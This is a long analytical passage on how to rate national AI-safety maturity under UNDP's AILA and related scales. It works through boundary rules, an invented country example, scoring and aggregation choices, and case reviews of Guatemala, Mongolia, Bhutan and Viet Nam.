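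A person who has wrongly lost a benefit needs somewhere to report the mistake and somebody with the power to restore the payments. How well a complaints route should work at the systematic level is uncertain. In the Compass's descriptors for consumer protection, a functional watchdog appears only at the differentiating level, so a slow route is probably compatible with "systematic". A complaints route is not enough by itself, because it starts to work only after somebody has been harmed. UNDP has called for trust and safety to move from reactive, crisis-focused measures towards anticipating harm.

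Some of these features matter more than others. A reasonable rule, though none of the organisations states it, is that a country is systematic for safety when, in its priority areas, one written standard applies to all comparable systems, a named body is responsible for that standard, and records show that most offices follow it, including some where the staff have changed. Funding may be limited and the complaints route slow, but both should exist. What counts as "most" is a matter of judgement. Half seems too few to call the practice normal, while requiring all would contradict UNDP's acceptance of weak enforcement.

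### The boundaries with "basic" and "differentiating"

UNDP's material is inconsistent about where "basic" ends. The Compass puts isolated projects at the basic level, but Guatemala received an opportunistic level overall for isolated efforts. For safety, the inconsistency matters less if the assessor counts isolated safeguards instead of isolated AI projects. A government that uses AI in ten ministries and checks none of it is basic for safety, however advanced its technology. If one ministry tests its system properly, the country has begun to be opportunistic.

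A country that is aware of the risks but has done nothing about them is harder to place. In the Compass's row on human rights, a country that recognises digital rights but takes no action counts as opportunistic. By analogy, a minister's speech about the dangers of deepfakes could move a country out of "basic", which seems too generous. A stricter and more useful minimum for "opportunistic" is one working safeguard, or a draft standard that officials are consulting on.

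Enforcement is the main difference between the systematic level and the fourth level, differentiating. The assessor can ask what happened the last time an office broke the rule. In a systematic country, the responsible body may have sent a reminder or not noticed, whereas in a differentiating country it would have made the office test the system or switch it off. UNDP also expects a government at the fourth level to use metrics, so the responsible body should know how many systems failed their tests and whether the number is falling.

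The Compass's differentiating descriptor for emerging technologies concerns actively promoting growth, so it does not help here. A government could satisfy it by giving AI companies tax breaks without helping people harmed by AI.

### The same boundary on other scales

Other organisations distinguish their lower and middle levels in a similar way, but a country can reach the middle level on one scale and not on another.

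| Scale | Below the line | Above the line | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNDP, general definitions | Opportunistic | Systematic | Uncoordinated activity gives way to planned priorities |
| Digital Cooperation Organization | Active | Operational | The government publishes what it was drafting |
| ASEAN | Emerging | Promising | Basic, often reactive measures become established but inconsistent ones |
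| Oxford's general cybersecurity model | Formative | Established | Ad hoc activity gives way to arrangements that work |

DCO's dividing line is the easiest to apply because it depends mostly on whether something has been published. For policies and regulations, the governance framework, the ethical framework and the guidelines on bias, the second answer describes drafting and the third a published text. For the oversight body, the second answer describes discussions and the third a body that exists. Two assessors would rarely disagree about whether a government has published something, but a government can reach the third answer by publishing a framework that nobody has read yet. Adoption across several sectors, monitoring and enforcement do much to make a safeguard effective, but they mostly belong to the fourth answer, one step later than the features above would place them.

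ASEAN has only three tiers, and even the lowest, "emerging", assumes that a country has basic governance frameworks and risk management. There is no separate tier for countries with nothing in place, so "emerging" covers UNDP's basic level and at least part of the opportunistic one. The roadmap recommends that emerging countries develop a national AI strategy, name a body to coordinate AI initiatives and build mechanisms for risk mitigation and monitoring, so they probably lack these. It recommends that countries in the promising tier empower their national body, which implies that they already have one but that it is weak.

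ASEAN and UNDP disagree most about coordination. In ASEAN's promising tier, the major governance mechanisms exist but "lack full coordination and consolidation". UNDP treats a lack of coordination as the mark of an opportunistic country. If a country's central bank, health regulator and digital agency each have a serious AI rule but the rules conflict, the country fits ASEAN's description of "promising" well. Under UNDP's definitions it would probably be opportunistic, because nobody has decided which areas come first or made the rules compatible.

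GCSCC's metric for AI has no levels, and the centre does not say how many of the 59 indicators a country needs to meet, so they work better as a checklist. One indicator is that different regulators' rules on AI cybersecurity are aligned and come with comprehensive guidance. Checking for this would expose the conflict between the three rules.

The Oxford centre does have a graded scale for cybersecurity in general, the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations, whose five stages are start-up, formative, established, strategic and dynamic. Activity at the formative stage may be ad hoc or disorganised. At the established stage, the arrangements are in place and there is evidence that they work. UNDP also calls its second and third levels for regulation "formative" and "established", but accepts weak enforcement at the third. A country whose cybercrime law has led to almost no prosecutions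 might therefore be "established" on UNDP's scale and only "formative" on Oxford's.

An assessor should therefore never assume that levels in the same position on two scales are equivalent. If a government reports that it is at DCO's third level for AI governance, the assessor can conclude at most that it has published a framework. Whether the government is systematic in UNDP's sense depends on what its offices have done since.

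### An invented country

Sarovia, an invented country, uses AI in a few public services. Its labour ministry runs a chatbot that advises people on their rights at work. Before the launch, two employees red-teamed it, meaning they tried to make it fail. They found that it gave the wrong notice periods when people asked in the country's second language, and the supplier fixed the fault. The social affairs ministry bought a tool that screens benefit applications and flags suspicious ones, but nobody checked it before the purchase. The digital agency has drafted a guideline on testing AI and sent it to the ministries for comment.

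Sarovia is at the opportunistic level. It is above the basic level because the chatbot test was a safeguard that found a real fault, and the draft shows that officials have recognised the problem. But the test was ad hoc and depended on two people, nobody checked the more dangerous of the two systems, and the draft does not yet impose any obligations.

Each row of the next table adds one change to the facts in the row before it. The second column shows the result under the rule proposed above, and the third shows which of DCO's five answers on a national AI governance framework would fit.

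| Change | Safety level | DCO answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting facts) | Opportunistic | 2 |
| The social affairs ministry tests its screening tool | Opportunistic | 2 |
| The government publishes the guideline as a binding rule | Opportunistic | 3 |
| The digital agency becomes responsible for the rule and for complaints, with two paid posts | Opportunistic | 3 |
| A year later, files show that 9 of the 12 systems under the rule passed a test before use | Systematic | 3 |

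The first change makes people in Sarovia safer but does not change the country's level. Both ministries now test their systems, but for different things. The labour ministry looks for wrong answers, while the social affairs ministry looks only for leaks of personal data and would miss a tool that flags too many single parents. A third ministry that bought a system would not have to test it.

The scales diverge after the second change. The governance framework moves from DCO's second answer to its third on the day of publication. An assessor using only the Compass's descriptor for regulation might also call Sarovia systematic at this point, since it has a substantive rule and weak enforcement. That rating would be too early for safety as a whole, because no office has yet done anything differently.

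The third change is the most debatable. A generous assessor could move Sarovia up to "systematic" at this point, because it now has a standard, a responsible body, some money and a place to complain, and UNDP defines "systematic" in terms of planned progress on priorities. But new bodies often do very little, which is a reason to wait. If the two posts stayed vacant for a year, the assessor would have to withdraw the level.

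The files show that Sarovia's testing is "systematic". Nine of the 12 systems were tested, and 75 per cent is enough to call testing normal practice. The practice has also survived a change of staff, since the labour ministry's two testers have left and their successors ran the same test on a new version of the chatbot. Three ministries ignored the rule and faced no consequences. Such weak enforcement is compatible with "systematic" but would keep Sarovia out of the differentiating level.

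Sarovia's level depends on how many systems passed a test, according to the files. If only 2 of the 12 had passed, Sarovia would still be opportunistic, even with the same rule, agency and two posts. The level also depends on whether the agency's list is complete. If the agency had overlooked another ten systems that ministries acquired through software updates, and none had passed a test, the true figure would be 9 out of 22, or 41 per cent. The assessor should therefore check how the agency compiled its list before relying on the percentage.

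### Hard cases

Sometimes one sector has a strong standard and the others have none. For example, a central bank may require every bank to test the AI it uses for lending decisions, and may inspect the results and fine banks that don't comply. Banking alone would rate above "systematic", but the country's level depends on whether the sector was part of a plan. If the government compared the risks across sectors and decided to begin with lending, the country fits UNDP's definition of the systematic level, which requires progress only in priority areas. If the central bank acted alone and nobody has considered AI in hospitals or the benefits system, the country is opportunistic despite its strong banking standard.

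DCO is more lenient about this case. Under its explanatory note, an oversight body responsible for only specific sectors can qualify for the third answer. Publishing two results, such as "opportunistic nationally, with banking well ahead", is the most informative solution. But in a small country where banks are almost the only users of AI in decisions about people, a banking standard covers nearly all such systems, and "systematic" would be fair even without a national plan.

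The opposite problem is a national standard that nobody applies. Viet Nam is a partial example. Truong Dang (2025) reports that two major laws of 2025 turned many of UNESCO's ethical principles into legislation, but that UNESCO's assessment found these frameworks still largely at the policy level. This was unsurprising, since the laws were only months old, and it doesn't mean they will fail.

If the assessor samples 20 files and finds no sign of the AI safety standard in any of them, the country is opportunistic, even if the standard appears in the official gazette. Read literally, the Compass's regulation row would put this country at the systematic level, because enforcement is weak at that level too. But for data protection, the Compass distinguishes weak enforcement from none: ineffective legislation with no enforcement is opportunistic, and a functional authority appears at the systematic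 level. UNDP also makes trust depend on whether citizens actually experience protection, which supports scoring an unapplied standard as opportunistic. For a new law, the assessor can add the date it took effect and suggest checking the files again in a year.

The last hard case is consistent practice without a written rule. Suppose a small island state buys all its software through one procurement office. For five years, the office has asked every AI supplier for test results in the local language and has turned down those who had none. No law, decree or guideline requires this. The country would get the lowest answer on DCO's question about a governance framework, because it has no approved framework and isn't drafting one. But it would get full marks on ASEAN's risk assessment criterion, which counts self-imposed measures.

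UNDP's descriptors don't settle whether the island is opportunistic or systematic. They class an informal approach to leadership as opportunistic and a formal one as systematic, which counts against the island. But for government in general, they mention legislative backing only at the transformational level, so a systematic country doesn't necessarily need a law. The assessor should look for anything written that a new employee would follow. If the office uses a standard form with a box for test results, the form is in effect the common standard, and the island can be systematic. If the practice exists only in the procurement director's head, the country is opportunistic, even though its people may be better protected than those of a neighbour with a published framework. The director could quickly change the level by writing the procedure down and having the finance minister sign it.

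## Turning answers into a score and a level

To turn the agreed answers into a level, assessors give each answer a number, put the numbers on a common scale, decide how much each one counts, combine them, and compare the result with the cut-offs between levels. Every step involves a choice, and a different choice can change the level even if the answers stay the same.

Montenegro's 2024 AILA is a good example because its three pillars ended up at three different levels. Digital Watch reports these results.

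| Pillar | Score out of 5 | Level | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government as user | 2.4 | Systematic | Early but coordinated efforts; no dedicated procurement system; little capacity to develop AI in-house |
| Government as enabler | 3.2 | Differentiating | Progress on infrastructure, skills and innovation funding; weaker rural networks; data policies stronger on paper than in practice |
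| Ethical AI | 1.4 | Opportunistic | Minimal institutional support for safety, transparency, inclusivity and accountability |

Much of what raises the enabler pillar's score has little to do with safety. For example, 4G networks reach 98 per cent of Montenegro's population and 5G reaches 75 per cent, which helps companies offer AI services but doesn't help anyone challenge a wrong decision. The assessors recommended a new body for AI governance and ethics.

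UNDP describes AILA as using both quantitative and qualitative data. Its scores therefore draw on statistics, such as network coverage, and on people's judgements, which are harder to convert into numbers.

### Giving each answer a number

Governments can assess themselves with the worksheet for the OECD's AI Policy Toolkit, which uses a typical set of answers (OECD, 2026). For each policy priority, such as a multi-year budget for the national AI strategy, an official ticks "no / don't know", "planned", "in progress" or "yes / implemented". To average these answers, an assessor has to convert them to numbers. On a scale from 0 to 5, the obvious choice is equally spaced values: 0, 1.67, 3.33 and 5.

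The answers are ordered categories. "Implemented" is better than "in progress", which is better than "planned", but nobody has measured by how much. Scoring them in equal steps assumes that moving from "planned" to "in progress" is worth as much as moving from "in progress" to "implemented". That is doubtful for safety, since a rule that officials are still drafting does not yet protect anyone.

Suppose two countries answer questions about three safeguards. The last two rows of the table show the averages of their answers, first with equal steps and then with a larger final step.

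| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Implemented | In progress |
| Incident reporting | Planned | In progress |
| Redress | Planned | In progress |
| Mean with steps 0, 1.67, 3.33, 5 | 2.78 | 3.33 |
| Mean with steps 0, 1, 2, 5 | 2.33 | 2.00 |

Country B is ahead when the steps between answers are equal and behind when the final step is larger, although both sets of numbers keep the answers in the right order. The assessor can't tell from the answers which set is correct, so they have to decide how much a working safeguard is worth compared with a draft, and should state that decision next to the score.

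UNDP's levels are ordered categories too. Averaging a level 2 and a level 4 to get a 3 assumes that the distance from opportunistic to systematic equals the distance from systematic to differentiating. It also gives the same score to a country that is systematic in every area and one that is opportunistic in half its areas and differentiating in the rest. Otsuka shows a partial remedy from UNDP's general digital assessment, a dashboard that shows the spread of responses beside each grade. In the example, connectivity technology has a grade of 3.5 and a spread of 1.6.

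A median depends only on the order of the answers, so it needs no assumption about the distances between them. But country A's median answer is "planned", which doesn't reflect the one safeguard it has in force. With so few items, it is simpler to count the safeguards in force, which gives one for country A and none for country B.

### Putting different measures on one scale

Indicators come in different units, such as percentages, counts and ratings, and an assessor can't average them until they are on the same scale. UNDP's Compass uses min-max rescaling, which places each country between the lowest and the highest in the world. In the Compass's range of 0 to 5, the formula is:

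score = 5 × (x − x<sub>min</sub>) / (x<sub>max</sub> − x<sub>min</sub>)

Here x is the country's value, and x<sub>min</sub> and x<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest values of any country. For categories, UNDP assigns each one a number and rescales the numbers in the same way, keeping their order and spacing. Any arbitrary choice about spacing therefore carries through to the final score. The formula would give the lowest country a zero, but UNDP specifies that no country gets one, so there must be some small adjustment at the bottom.

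The scale is relative because its end points are other countries' results, so a country's score can fall while its performance improves. Suppose an indicator counts safety inspections of AI systems per year, and the lowest country carries out 10 each year. If a country carries out 40 and the leader carries out 80, the country scores 5 × 30 / 70 = 2.14. The next year it carries out 50, but the leader carries out 120, so its score falls to 5 × 40 / 110 = 1.82. On an absolute scale, where assessors fix the end points in advance, its score would have risen if those end points were 10 and 100.

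| Year | Country's inspections | Leader's inspections | Relative score | Absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 80 | 2.14 | 1.67 |
| Second | 50 | 120 | 1.82 | 2.22 |

If the systematic level begins just above 2, the country drops from systematic to opportunistic on the relative scale but rises from opportunistic to systematic on the absolute scale.

Relative scales have two further drawbacks for safety. The leading country always gets a 5, however poor its safeguards are. If the best country tested only 3 in 10 of its public AI systems, it would still get full marks for testing. One exceptional country can also lower every other country's score. If the leader had carried out 310 inspections in the first year, the score of 2.14 would have been 0.5. Min-max rescaling is sensitive to outliers because it uses the most extreme values as its end points, although UNDP writes that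 normalisation helps reduce their influence.

A country's rank depends on other countries' results even more than its score does. UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, publishes a readiness index for frontier technologies and warns that differences in rank may not reflect differences in underlying capacity. Scores are a better guide, as UNCTAD says, but a score on a relative scale still depends partly on other countries' results that year.

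Moving the end points over time has some merit, because as AI spreads, a number of inspections that was adequate in 2024 may be too small in 2026. But the reason for raising the standard should be greater risk at home, such as more AI systems in hospitals, not another country's progress.

This matters for AILA because UNDP presents its method as suitable for monitoring progress. UNDP lists global indicators, expert insights and stakeholder perspectives among the inputs to an AILA. If staff rescale the indicators against other countries, part of the score depends on those countries' results. A government that repeats its assessment should therefore keep the original values, so that it can compare 40 inspections with 50 instead of a rescaled 2.14 with 1.82.

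### Weights, overlaps and missing data

The Compass gives equal weight to every pillar and every sub-pillar. Individual indicators within a sub-pillar can count for more or less, depending on two factors:

- Relevance: an indicator directly connected with digital development gets 1, and one that relates to it only partially gets 0.5.
- Overlap: UNDP divides 1 by the number of indicators that measure much the same thing, so two overlapping indicators get 0.5 each and three get 0.33 each.

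UNDP gives fixed download speed and mobile upload speed as an example of overlap, because both depend on the same infrastructure. Multiplying the two factors is the natural way to combine them, although UNDP does not say this explicitly. The next table applies the rules to an invented sub-pillar on safety.

| Indicator | Relevance | Overlap | Weight | Share of total | Country's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
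| AI incident reporting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 1 |
| Cybercrime law | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% | 4 |
| Cybercrime policy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% | 4 |
| General quality of regulation | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 20% | 3 |

The weighted mean is (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3) / 2.5 = 2.6. A plain average of the four scores would be 3.0, because the two cybercrime indicators would make up half of it. The rule on overlap is valuable for safety, where several indicators are often different measures of whether a country has a cybersecurity policy.

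UNDP's last instruction is to divide by "the total number of indicator scores" in the sub-pillar, which presumably means the sum of the weights, 2.5 here. Dividing by the number of indicators instead would give the country 6.5 / 4, or only 1.6, and a country with full marks on everything could not get above 3.1. Readers can check this in the Compass's code, which UNDP publishes.

Equal weights for pillars are easy to defend because no ministry can complain that another's subject counts for more. The IMF also uses a simple average of four dimensions for its AI Preparedness Index, and advises readers to look for areas to improve instead of ranking countries. But equal weighting is still a judgement, because it implies that a point gained on infrastructure makes up for a point lost on safeguards.

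Missing data can affect a score as much as the weights do. UNDP accepts an indicator into the Compass only if data exist for more than 70 per cent of 193 countries, or about 135. This rule limits gaps in the data, but it probably also excludes most indicators specific to AI safety, because few governments publish comparable figures on AI incidents or tests of imported models.

UNDP can estimate values that are still missing. It may interpolate between earlier and later years, carry forward the nearest figure or the trend, average the values of neighbouring or similar countries, or run a statistical model ten times and take the mean. Users of the Compass can display these estimates, but UNDP leaves them out of the scores. This is sensible for safety, because a neighbour's system for reporting AI incidents is not evidence that a country has one.

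Leaving out an indicator that has no data can also be misleading. Suppose there were no data on incident reporting in the invented sub-pillar. If the assessor drops that indicator and averages the rest, the score rises from 2.6 to 3.7, so the missing data make the country look safer. Other ways of handling missing data give very different scores.

| Treatment of the missing answer | Score for the sub-pillar |
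|---|---|
| Count it as "no", worth 0 | 2.2 |
| Give half the points, worth 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Leave it out | 3.7 |

The OECD worksheet suggests the lowest of these scores, because it puts "no" and "don't know" in the same box. ASEAN's rule for inconclusive evidence gives the middle one, and the Compass leaves out indicators that have no data. None of the three is obviously right, because the true score could be anywhere from 2.2, if the country has no incident reporting at all, to 4.2, if its incident reporting deserves full marks. An assessor who publishes a single number should at least add the share of indicators that had data, as the Compass does.

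### Combining the pillars

The combinations below use Montenegro's pillar scores to illustrate how the choice of method affects an overall level. UNDP did not publish these combinations.

- Equal-weight mean: (2.4 + 3.2 + 1.4) / 3 = 2.33
- Geometric mean, the cube root of the product: ∛(2.4 × 3.2 × 1.4) = 2.21
- Lowest pillar: 1.4

If the systematic level begins just above 2, Montenegro is systematic overall under both means. Only the lowest-pillar rule places it at the opportunistic level, which reflects its weak safeguards.

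Because the overall score is an equal-weight mean, a strong pillar can offset almost any weakness in another. If Montenegro had scored 0.5 on ethical AI, its mean would still have been 2.03, and it would have been rated systematic overall with almost no protection for people affected by AI.

Index designers sometimes prefer the geometric mean because it penalises uneven results, but the penalty is strong only when a pillar is close to zero. At Montenegro's actual scores, the geometric mean is only 0.12 below the ordinary mean. The ethical AI score would have to drop to about 1.04 for the geometric mean to fall to 2.0, and to 0.5 for it to fall to 1.57.

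Another advantage of the lowest-pillar rule is that it doesn't depend on the distances between levels. It requires only that "opportunistic" be lower than "systematic" in every pillar. But the rule has practical disadvantages. Montenegro could greatly improve its procurement and its rural networks without changing its overall level, which would discourage the ministries doing the work. A single mistaken rating could also decide the result, and a mistakenly low score is more likely when an assessment covers more areas. UNDP does not seem to use the rule, since Guatemala's overall level is higher than that of its weakest pillar.

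Safety affects the overall score even less than the ethics pillar does, because it is only one of that pillar's four parts, according to UNDP's slides on the original AIRA. If the four parts have equal weight and so do the three pillars, safety accounts for a quarter of a third, or one twelfth, of the overall mean. Going from no safeguards (0) to the best possible ones (5) would then raise a country's overall score by only 0.42.

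Even the pillar score is not enough to work out the safety score. If the four parts of the ethical AI pillar have equal weight, a pillar score of 1.4 means that they add up to 5.6. Safety could be 0.8 (probably "basic") with the others at 1.6 each, or 2.6 (probably "systematic") with the others at 1.0 each. Digital Watch describes institutional support as minimal for all four parts, so a high safety score is unlikely for Montenegro.

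### Where the cut-offs lie

AILA's cut-offs have to be inferred from published pairs of score and level. The next table lists these pairs, along with some from UNDP's two general digital tools, which use the same level names.

| Tool | Country | Score | Published level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILA | Montenegro, ethical AI | 1.4 | Opportunistic |
| AILA | Guatemala, overall | 2.0 | Opportunistic |
| AILA | Montenegro, government as user | 2.4 | Systematic |
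| AILA | Montenegro, government as enabler | 3.2 | Differentiating |
| Compass | Eswatini, people | 2 | Systematic |
| Digital readiness assessment | Eswatini, overall | 2.6 | Systematic |
| Digital readiness assessment | Malawi, overall | 2.7 | Opportunistic |

Judging by the AILA pairs, the boundary between opportunistic and systematic lies somewhere from 2.0 to 2.4, and the one between systematic and differentiating somewhere from 2.4 to 3.2. The simplest rule that fits all four pairs is to round the score up to the next whole number. Scores above 1 and up to 2 would then be opportunistic, those above 2 and up to 3 systematic, and those above 3 and up to 4 differentiating. This rule would also divide a five-point scale into five equal levels.

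The rule is an inference from only four pairs. A boundary at 2.25 would fit them equally well, and would move Montenegro's geometric mean of 2.21 from systematic to opportunistic. The two countries' assessments also used different pillars, so UNDP may have changed the cut-offs between them. Any cut-offs in UNDP's methodology note should replace the ones inferred here.

The Compass probably has its boundary at 2 as well. UNDP's *Eswatini* rates scores of 2.06 and 2.67 as systematic, along with a score of 2 for the people pillar, but Guatemala's 2.0 is opportunistic. Rounding could explain the difference, as Guatemala's unrounded score may have been 1.97. Three of the four sub-pillars in Eswatini's people pillar score 2.67, 2.06 and 2.63, and the fourth, civic engagement, appears to score 0.62, which would be basic on its own. Their average is 1.995, so the pillar seems to have reached the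 systematic level through rounding.

UNDP's digital readiness assessment is less consistent. UNDP's *Eswatini's Digital Transformation* (2024) rates an overall score of 2.6 as systematic, while Malawi's digital readiness assessment rates 2.7 as opportunistic, so the two can't share a cut-off. Malawi's scale puts "opportunistic" at 2 and "systematic" at 3, so its scores are apparently rounded down to assign a level. Rounding down would make Montenegro's use of AI opportunistic and its ethical AI basic, each one level lower than the published result.

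Otsuka's slides show an unnamed country at the opportunistic level with a stage score of 3.27. Its six pillar scores average 3.67, so the figures may be left over from a template and are too unreliable to use as evidence of a cut-off.

UNDP's *Helping societies transform with inclusive tech* states that the digital readiness assessment is not designed to be comparative. The results for Malawi and Eswatini are a good reason to respect that limit, because Eswatini ranks higher by level name even though Malawi ranks higher by score.

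Cut-offs also make the choice of numbers for each answer matter more, because two plausible sets of numbers can place the same country two levels apart. Country B, in the earlier example, had three safeguards in progress and none in force. With equal steps it scored 3.33, which under the inferred cut-offs would make it differentiating, the level at which UNDP expects strong enforcement. With the larger final step it scored 2.0, which would make it opportunistic.

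### Scores close to a boundary

When a score is near a cut-off, one answer can decide the level. Suppose a safety score is the average of ten equally weighted items, each rated by level, and the ratings add up to 20. The average is 2.0, which makes the country opportunistic under the inferred cut-offs. If an assessor raises one rating by one level, the average becomes 2.1 and the country is systematic. A disagreement about whether an ordinary IT help desk counts as a channel for reporting AI failures could be enough to change the country's level.

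Random errors have a similar effect. Suppose the correct ratings average 2.2, but each of the ten has a one-in-five chance of being a level too high and the same chance of being a level too low. Each rating then has a variance of 0.4, and if the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is √(0.4 / 10) = 0.2. More than a fifth of the time, the assessors would report an average of 2.0 or lower and call a systematic country opportunistic. Errors are often not independent, because a generous assessor is likely to be generous on every item, and averaging doesn't cancel shared errors.

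The choice of respondents adds to the uncertainty. UNDP does not aim for statistical significance or national representativeness in its digital readiness survey, and advises teams to seek knowledgeable respondents rather than large numbers of them. This is reasonable for a quick diagnosis, but another knowledgeable group could easily have produced a score 0.1 higher or lower.

A team can check in an afternoon whether the level depends on a disputed answer by recalculating the score with each disputed answer at its other plausible value. If the level never changes, the team can publish it with some confidence. If it changes, the team should publish both levels and name the answer that separates them.

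The descriptors can then help to decide the level. Guatemala's 2.0 is on the inferred boundary, but the isolated efforts that the Joint SDG Fund describes fit the opportunistic level well. Even if one more favourable answer had raised the score to 2.1, "systematic" would have been the wrong word, because the efforts would have been no better coordinated.

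## What published assessments found and what countries did next

UNDP has assessed Guatemala, Mongolia, Bhutan and Viet Nam since 2024, and summaries of all four are public. Readers can compare each country's result with the facts behind it, but they can't check the scoring because item-level scores are not available. Only Guatemala's summary gives a level for regulation and ethics, and none gives a figure like Montenegro's 1.4 for ethical AI.

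| Country | Assessment | Overall result in the summaries | Result on safety or ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | AILA, 2025; early results in February 2026 | 2.0, opportunistic | Basic |
| Mongolia | AILA, 2025 | 3.0, systematic | No level; clear ethical and regulatory frameworks missing |
| Bhutan | AIRA, 2024 | No score or level | No level; comprehensive ethical frameworks missing |
| Viet Nam | AILA, 2025 | No score or level | No level; weak safeguards |

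### Whether the facts support the levels

Guatemala's "basic" rating for regulation and ethics fits its lack of clear regulatory and governance frameworks. According to the Joint SDG Fund, the country also has no regulatory sandboxes (schemes that let companies test new systems under supervision) and few binding standards for data quality. Its people have basic digital skills but not yet the skills to oversee AI systems, so the country depends more on foreign systems. A new law would do little to reduce this dependence, because Guatemala would still need people who can find faults in imported models.

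The published findings mostly cover rules and capacity. If one ministry had properly tested its chatbot, that would be enough for an opportunistic level under the minimum suggested earlier. The fund mentions no such test, but it doesn't say whether the assessors looked for one. The findings therefore support the rating well on rules but don't verify what ministries do in practice.

Guatemala's overall score of 2.0 is harder to explain. Its regulation and ethics pillar is rated basic, and the other two, the AI ecosystem and the government's use of AI, are rated opportunistic. Under the rounding-up rule inferred earlier from other results, a basic pillar scores at most 1 and an opportunistic one at most 2, so three equally weighted pillars could average no more than (1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1.67.

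Pillar scores of 1.3, 2.35 and 2.35 would give the right average but would barely fit Montenegro's results, where 1.4 was opportunistic and 2.4 was systematic. So the rounding-up rule may be wrong, UNDP may have changed the cut-offs when it changed the pillars, or the overall score may not be an equal-weight mean. This uncertainty is a good reason not to assign a level from the inferred cut-offs alone.

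Mongolia has the highest score of the four and the weakest match between its level and its safeguards. UNDP's *A Matter of Choice* (2025) places it in a "Systematization Stage", which is presumably the systematic level. According to UNDP's *AI and Mongolia* (2025), the country did particularly well on digital infrastructure, partly because of a government platform that offers more than 1,200 public services. A platform that large requires coordination, so "systematic" is plausible for the country as a whole.

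It is not plausible for safety. UNDP lists "the absence of clear ethical and regulatory frameworks" among Mongolia's problems, and Guatemala's regulation and ethics were rated basic for almost the same reason. Assuming equal weights, if Mongolia's ethics pillar had scored 1.0, the other two pillars would have needed to average 4.0 for an overall score of 3.0. If it had scored 2.0, they would have needed to average 3.5. Both averages seem high for a country with few AI specialists, too little computing power and fragmented data, so the ethics pillar may have scored better than UNDP's description suggests.

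Details are best checked in the full report, UNDP's *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment of Mongolia* (2025), which UNDP produced jointly with the government, because the shorter articles are not always reliable. *AI and Mongolia* reports a shortage of more than 27,000 information technology professionals, while UNDP's *Navigating the Next Great Divergence* (2025) reports that the country already has 27,000.

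UNDP reports that assessors found strong digital infrastructure and policy foundations in Bhutan, but no comprehensive ethical frameworks. *UNDP highlights Bhutan’s AI challenges in new report* (2025), from the national broadcaster BBS, specifies that the missing frameworks were those for ensuring accountability, transparency and safety. On these facts alone, an assessor might rate Bhutan's safeguards as basic.

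But Bhutan did have one relevant text, the Royal Civil Service Commission's *Guideline for Generative Artificial Intelligence Usage in the Civil Service 2024* (2025), which recommends ethical and effective practices for using generative AI across the civil service. This makes "opportunistic" the better level for safety, although a guideline on generative AI would probably not cover a hospital's software for reading X-rays. GovTech, the government's technology agency, helped write the guideline, yet its own *Bhutan National AI Strategy* (2025) states that the country has no measures to prevent risks such as bias, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. GovTech evidently does not count advice to officials as a preventive measure, and a strict assessor might agree.

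### Two assessments of Viet Nam

UNDP and UNESCO assessed Viet Nam at about the same time. UNDP presented its findings in Hanoi on 18 March 2025. UNDP's *Viet Nam Accelerates AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2025) reports that the country had an AI strategy, but its legal framework and technical standards were incomplete, especially on data management and ethics. Few AI experts worked in the public sector, so agencies relied heavily on private companies. *Public sector in Vietnam holds great potential for AI adoption*, by the national radio broadcaster VOV, adds that there were no clear guidelines, risk assessment was inadequate and personal data received too little attention.

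Courts were using AI despite these gaps. VOV says the courts' virtual assistants draw on more than 160,000 legal documents and over a million rulings, and can reduce the workload of judges and court officials by 30 per cent. It does not report how often the assistants are wrong. A safety assessor would need the error rate more than the time saved, because a judge who relies on a misquoted law could seriously harm someone.

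A study by the Institute for Policy Studies and Media Development (IPS) found that 87 per cent of public-sector projects with AI lay dormant, the Vietnam News Agency reports. IPS's *A Quick Review of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Government Agencies in Vietnam* (2025) probably summarises the same study, which drew on official reports and interviews. Neither IPS's summary nor UNDP's press release includes the figure, so it is unclear how many projects it covers or what "dormant" means. A project might be dormant because it failed a test, the money ran out or nobody wanted it.

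Dormancy affects how an assessor should collect evidence. If only 13 projects in 100 are active, a random sample of 20 project files would contain two or three active systems on average, so the assessor should first find out which systems are running and then sample from those. Dormancy does not measure safety, because a chatbot that nobody uses has no chance to give bad advice.

In 2024, UNDP and IPS examined the public service websites of all 63 provinces in Viet Nam and found chatbots on 37, according to a UNDP analyst in The Hanoi Times' *Unlocking AI's potential in Vietnam's public sector*. Only 14 provinces had interactive chatbots, and many of those were ineffective. Anyone could have repeated this check at the time by opening the websites, but Viet Nam has since merged its provinces into 34. The check covered how well the chatbots worked but not whether their advice was correct.

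"Opportunistic" is the safety level that best fits these facts, because agencies were using AI in courts, public security and traffic monitoring before the common standards were ready. In April 2025 UNDP highlighted weak safeguards. UNDP's *AI could widen global inequalities* later cited the same assessment for the government's strong political will. Both may be accurate, since a government can have strong political will and still have weak safeguards.

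The science ministry led UNESCO's assessment, which began in August 2024. According to BIIA, a trade association that reposted UNESCO's announcement, the assessors came from policy research institutions and government agencies. The most detailed account is by a ministry official, Trinh (2026), whose *Assessing Artificial intelligence (AI) readiness using UNESCO's RAM tool* reports that the assessment involved more than 100 stakeholders and over 180 indicators.

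The report, launched on 27 October 2025, was more favourable about the law. Trinh writes that Viet Nam had a fairly complete legal basis for cybersecurity, data and digital government, but that ethical principles for AI were scattered across it and no dedicated mechanism monitored them. According to Truong (2025), in *Viet Nam shapes AI ethics in line with UNESCO standards*, the country also had no central body to coordinate AI and no binding means of enforcement. People with disabilities and ethnic minorities had little real part in designing or introducing AI systems, and there was almost no data on minority languages.

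| Subject | UNDP's assessment, March 2025 | UNESCO's assessment, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main focus | AI in the public sector | Laws, institutions, society and the economy |
| Law | Incomplete, especially on data and ethics | Strong foundation without binding enforcement |
| Coordination | Limited data sharing between agencies | No central body; fragmented implementation |
| Use in practice | Most projects dormant; 14 provinces with interactive chatbots | No comparable count in the summaries |
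| Overall grade | None in the summaries | None in the summaries |

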